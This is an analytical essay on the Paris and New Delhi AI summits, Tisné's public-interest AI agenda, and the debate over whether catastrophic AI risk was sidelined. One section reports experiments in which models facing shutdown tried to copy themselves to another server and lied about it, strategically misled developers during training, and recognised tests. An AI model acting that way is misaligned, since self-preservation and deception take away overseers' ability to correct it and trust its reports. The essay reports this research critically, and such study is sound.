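India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit kept the Paris emphasis on access and development, and its declaration drew more signatures. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Twelve were African, compared with seven in Paris, and the new signatories included Bangladesh, Nepal, Ethiopia and Bolivia. The total later passed 90, counting international organisations,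 according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

The Delhi declaration has seven themes, including shared AI resources, energy efficiency, skills and the use of AI in science. Much of this came from Paris, as did the reliance on voluntary measures. The signatories mostly "take note" of non-binding charters, platforms and guidelines.

They also dropped the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights" and "safety", along with any warning about market concentration. A section on "secure and trusted AI" replaces the language on safety and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". If the reports about American objections in Paris were right, Washington may have signed this time partly because the wording was milder, so including more signatories may have meant saying less.

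Tisné's own agenda did better in the side agreements and sessions. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* reported a voluntary commitment to develop datasets and tests for under-represented languages, the kind of shared resource he had been asking for. On 20 February, Current AI and Bhashini demonstrated their offline device, and Tisné, as Current AI's chair, interviewed Bouverot and Abhishek Singh, a senior organiser of the Indian summit.

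According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), the prototype could answer spoken questions about a photograph. It translated a Hindi question into English for its language model, then translated the answer back into Hindi. Current AI's engineers and Bhashini built it in about six weeks.

A device can speak 22 Indian languages and still depend on a model that works in English. This is a sensible shortcut, but it also shows how much work remains. Tisné told the session that one of the most important questions was how to stop AI from squashing the world's cultures into a few monocultures. Singh gave an example of what a model that works in English might miss. In a film he had seen, a tribal woman labelling images for an American company refused to mark a worm as a pest because she knew that it ate only dying leaves, but her manager told her she was wrong.

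Tisné then asked who should control knowledge like hers once it becomes training data. He mentioned the Māori view, as he understood it, that information about Māori culture is itself part of that culture. Singh thought communities must be involved but the rules would differ between fields such as farming and health. Bouverot suggested letting living artists refuse the use of their work while keeping older material available for training, but said she was "not really sure" beyond that.

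## Whether present-day harms displaced catastrophic risk

The Paris declaration left out catastrophic risk. People who welcomed the change of subject, or helped to bring it about, relied on three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. There is too little evidence of catastrophic risk.
2. Attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present-day harms.
3. A summit should give priority to what governments can act on now.

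A person can believe any one of these without believing the others. For example, a minister might think loss of control is quite likely but still keep it off the agenda because she sees nothing governments could do about it.

### Who made which claim

Bouverot mainly questioned the evidence for catastrophic risk. Shortly before the summit, she said of AI escaping human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says she dismissed existential risk itself as science fiction, which is harsher than her remark about the mood of late 2023. She also argued for setting priorities, saying that nobody can solve everything and that she wanted to make AI more concrete and work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

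Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the other two claims. She said that worry about existential risk had "drowned out" other concerns, and that much of the rhetoric did not translate into anything policymakers could do now. Sandra Wachter, the Oxford professor, had attended the Bletchley summit and called its focus on existential risk "really problematic".

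In the Tech Policy Press piece, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University welcomed the demise of AI safety. He called existential risks speculative and "a distraction from the real and urgent risks". But his list of real risks includes amateurs making biological weapons and new kinds of cyberattack, which most people would call catastrophic. He objects only to scenarios in which AI escapes control and wipes out humanity. He approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit, because the institute would keep testing whether models could help weapon-makers and hackers.

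Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, has since gone further. *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that extreme risks "are still science fiction". He sees AI's influence on how people think and vote as the real danger, and he noted that the companies with that influence, which compete with his own, are the ones talking about extreme risks.

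Tisné's position is harder to establish. A slide by Varoquaux (2025), a fellow member, shows that he sat on the French AI Commission with Mensch, Bouverot and Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about existential risk. Tisné therefore shares some responsibility for the commission's report, which rejected "horror scenarios". He is not known to have come any closer to endorsing the claim about evidence, and a report by fifteen people need not match what each of them thinks.

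Tisné is not known to have said that catastrophic risk crowds out present-day harms, though people around him did want to put those harms first. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that his former employer, the Omidyar Network, commissioned focus groups to help choose its AI projects, and that participants ranked racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property above existential risk. The claim that present-day harms should come first fits Tisné's work best, because he built his track around things that governments and donors could fund immediately. But he does not seem to have used it as an argument against working on safety.

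### Two meanings of control

Tisné's phrase "society must remain in control" is about who decides what AI is for. In AI safety, loss of control means that no one can stop an AI system any longer, and either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose a health insurer uses a model to reject claims. The model does exactly what the insurer wants and an engineer can turn it off in a second, so nobody has lost control in the safety sense, but the patients have no say. Now suppose a citizens' assembly chooses an admirable goal for a model, but society loses control of the model when it hides its errors and copies itself to another server.

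The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in an article by Geyiktepe that people should ask who defines an AI system's objective, as well as whether the system fails to meet it, because different parts of society want different things.

Tisné makes a similar distinction in his 2026 essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, which contains his only known reference to the people who work on AI safety. He writes that the "AI safety" movement (the quotation marks are his) uses "aligned" AI to mean "technology that does what its designers intend it to do". He does not say whether he thinks this kind of alignment matters. He also writes that how to direct AI, "or rein in where needed", is one of the most important questions of the day, but does not say what might need reining in.

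On Tisné's definition, alignment is not enough, because designers may intend the wrong things. It is still necessary, because a parliament cannot govern a system that the engineers who built it cannot stop. Loss of control in the safety sense would therefore defeat Tisné's aim too.

### The safety researchers' objections

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thought the organisers had downgraded safety to show that France would not put obligations on companies. After the draft declaration leaked, he called its failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. He also said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said the event looked like "a French industry fair".

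Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI. He compared the summit to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and journalists ignore an approaching comet. "Asteroid denial is back in full swing," he told Milmo (2025) in *‘Engine of inequality’: delegates discuss AI’s global impact at Paris summit*. The asteroid stood for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, which he expected in one to five years. He based this estimate on statements from the industry, which had good reasons to exaggerate how close such AI was.

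Yoshua Bengio's objection is the most persuasive because it does not depend on a forecast. He accepted that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, but he thought the harm could be so severe that governments should apply the precautionary principle and act before scientists agree. Bouverot wanted to work from the existing level of consensus, whereas Bengio argued that waiting for consensus was itself risky. He did not want to drop the rest of her programme, and said he embraced the goal of spreading AI's benefits "completely". After the summit he said it had missed the opportunity to take the risks of frontier models seriously.

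The critics were particularly annoyed by the treatment of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD had backed. Shakeel Hashim, who writes Transformer, complained that the organisers had pushed it "into a back room" as a side event while they gave executives the most prominence. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, compared the Paris meeting to a climate summit that ignored the UN climate panel's reports.

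The angriest response came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He thought the declaration was worse than nothing and that Macron had sold out to Mistral and to investors. He also blamed the Americans for demanding that the text not mention existential risk and then refusing to sign it. His best argument is that we can trust voluntary commitments only while we can learn from mistakes and correct them, which might be impossible with a sufficiently dangerous system.

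Some of this criticism was exaggerated. Mowshowitz wrote that the declaration contained nothing on transparency or earlier commitments, and Hashim wrote that Paris ignored the promises made in Seoul "entirely". The signatories did promise more work on transparency, and they "noted" the earlier commitments, though that was a weak gesture. Mowshowitz also contrasted market concentration and jobs with "actual risks from AI", suggesting that losing a livelihood was not a real risk. Remarks like that help explain why people who work on present-day harms suspect that safety advocates do not care about those harms.

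Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, called Macron's ambition to broaden the summit's agenda "commendable" but counted the lack of substantial safety commitments among its failures.

### The lab leaders

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on the technology's risks, and on the economic upheaval it would cause. He expected AI to match human abilities "almost certainly no later than 2030". His list does not divide neatly into present and future dangers, since economic upheaval was also a theme of the Paris summit. Prioritising democracies' lead in AI also suits Anthropic's interests as an American company that competes with Chinese ones.

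Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more diplomatic. He said in Paris that artificial general intelligence was "perhaps five years away" and carried "inherent risk", especially in agents that carry out tasks without human intervention. He thought that with enough time and care "we'll get it right". Afterwards he posted that the discussions had been "really useful". Mowshowitz read this as a very polite way of screaming that the house was on fire, but Hassabis may equally have meant that he had enjoyed the discussions. Google is also a core partner of Current AI, so his company was funding Tisné's project while he was warning about the technology.

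Sam Altman of OpenAI also attended and met Macron. The month before, he had written that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI". A year later, at the Delhi summit, he said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Both sides can use predictions like these. If the companies are right, governments have little time. Mensch suggests that the companies are selling something, in which case their warnings are also advertising. Settling the matter requires evidence that does not depend on what executives say.

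### How Tisné might answer

Tisné is not known to have replied publicly to Russell, Bengio or any of the other safety critics. But several of his arguments are relevant to their criticisms, and some support the critics' case.

A country that used only small AI models would still face catastrophic risk, because other people will go on building large ones, and an escaped model or an engineered virus would threaten that country too. This weakens a defence Tisné could offer, that his programme does not need the most dangerous models. In his essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he writes that scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, matter mostly at the frontier, and that people disagree about whether they still hold. A Kenyan health service, for example, may do well with a small model.

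He could also point to Current AI's work on accountability. The partnership's launch release lists "trust and safety" among its interests, and its audit tools might help detect dangerous behaviour as well as bias if somebody designed them to do so.

A July 2025 Bluesky post helps Tisné's case less. In it, he argued that governance should begin by finding out what works and what does not. That is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software, because the hospital can measure and fix its mistakes, but it is a poor approach to the kind of irreversible disaster that worries Mowshowitz.

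Tisné used a comparison with social media in 2010 to argue for acting early, but the comparison supports Bengio. A sceptic in 2010 could have said there was no evidence that social media would damage democracy. If what people could reasonably have foreseen justified early action then, it is hard to see why action on loss of control should have to wait for proof.

### Was there evidence?

By February 2025 there was some evidence of catastrophic risk, mostly from experiments. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, put leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to a new server. The attempts failed, and the models sometimes lied about them when questioned. That same month, Anthropic and Redwood Research showed Claude strategically misleading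 its developers during training. Bengio cited this sort of experiment as a sign of "self-preservation" at an event that Renaissance Numérique (2025) wrote up.

The researchers had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results did not show that a model would do the same in ordinary use, or that it could succeed. The first International AI Safety Report, published before the summit, found broad agreement that the models of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control. Experts disagreed greatly about the risk over the next several years. Bouverot was therefore roughly right about existing systems in a narrow sense, but "no evidence of that risk" was too strong, because the experiments were evidence of where the technology might be heading.

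The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired, still judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but found that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own for longer. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Good test results are therefore less reassuring, since a model may behave well because it has noticed the test.

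In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. This weakened the French position, because the French commission had compared earlier models with an online search, and that comparison no longer held for the new ones.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and it was not confident that the company's methods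 would have revealed a higher risk.

Twenty months after the Paris summit, METR still agreed that the risk from one leading company's models was low. But that assessment depended largely on something the companies are working hard to change, so it offers little support for leaving catastrophic risk until later.

### Did one danger crowd out the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the crowding-out claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks.

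People were much more worried about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Concern about one danger from AI does not seem to reduce concern about another.

This is good evidence about the public, but Mitchell and Wachter were complaining about policymakers. A summit lasts two days and a ministry has limited staff, so work on loss of control takes time away from discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a moderate version of this complaint. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that "outsized attention" to superintelligence weakens the governance that highly capable models already need.

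The institutional evidence does not suggest much crowding out either. RUSI, the British defence think tank, argues that Bletchley complemented work on AI's wider social effects at the UN, the OECD and the G20. On Bletchley's opening day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about present-day harms, asking whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

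Safety organisations also work on some of Tisné's concerns. In its recommendations for the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) mentioned its grants to academics working to reduce the concentration of power in the AI industry. Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI hosted the journalist Maria Ressa, who said that online information systems now reward lying. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, she blamed the AI experts in the audience.

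The Paris summit offers a rough test of the reverse claim, that catastrophic risk had been crowding out present-day harms. If it had, removing it should have made room for them. Jobs and energy did get observatories, but the declaration dropped discrimination by AI systems along with loss of control. The race to build AI is a likelier cause. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* warned during the summit that the race's "false urgency" was about to eclipse the public interest vision. Hashim blamed the sidelining of safety on national self-interest, which is much the same pressure.

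### What could governments have done?

The claim about priorities is reasonable in principle, since a summit that discusses only distant possibilities is of little use. But governments already had practical work to do on catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press noted that in late 2024 the British and American safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

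Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had also just published safety frameworks that governments could examine, and Mowshowitz reviewed them. Under Microsoft's framework, a model would cross the autonomy threshold if it could complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days. Elon Musk's xAI admitted that its plans for evaluating and preventing loss of control were "not fully developed". Ministers could have asked xAI when those plans would be ready, which would have been at least as concrete a step as creating an observatory.

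### Combining the agendas

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests splitting the summit into a core track on advanced AI and a broader one, where more participants would discuss its opportunities for the public interest. If that fails, governments could set up a separate forum on AI risk, modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on civilian nuclear technology, where countries shared technical knowledge and began to pay more attention to nuclear safety.

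Separate tracks would keep investment announcements from crowding out safety, and would spare Tisné's group from discussing bioweapons. But the countries with frontier companies could take the core track and leave everyone else with the other, which is the kind of exclusion France had promised to end. To prevent this, the core track would need seats for countries that do not build frontier models but would suffer if one went wrong.

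Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, wants to connect the subjects more closely. In *AI Safety Is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to Bengio's first report, he draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. Engineers in this field treat safety as a property of the whole system of technology, people and institutions, so a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. Dobbe thinks this approach could guide investment in public interest AI.

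The developer of a speech program for rural clinics, for example, might check that it transcribes accurately. A system safety engineer would also ask what happens when it mistranscribes a dose, whether the nurse has time to notice, and who can withdraw the program. These questions concern present-day harm, but asking them builds habits and institutions that would be useful with more dangerous systems. Those habits and institutions would not be enough for a model that deceives the people checking it, which would still need specialised tests.

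Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested linking the two agendas by having countries commit to good safety practice in exchange for help with AI. This could spread standards quickly, but it would put conditions on Kenya because of a danger that comes mainly from companies in California and China. It is also close to what Pouget warned of in 2024, that countries might accept a security-first approach in exchange for access.

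A fairer arrangement would give those countries some power over the frontier companies. Eileen Donahoe argued at a session in Delhi that middle powers and developing countries could pool their resources to influence AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Tisné wants largely the same countries to share data and open models. They could also share the cost of testing frontier models and refuse to buy any that fail.
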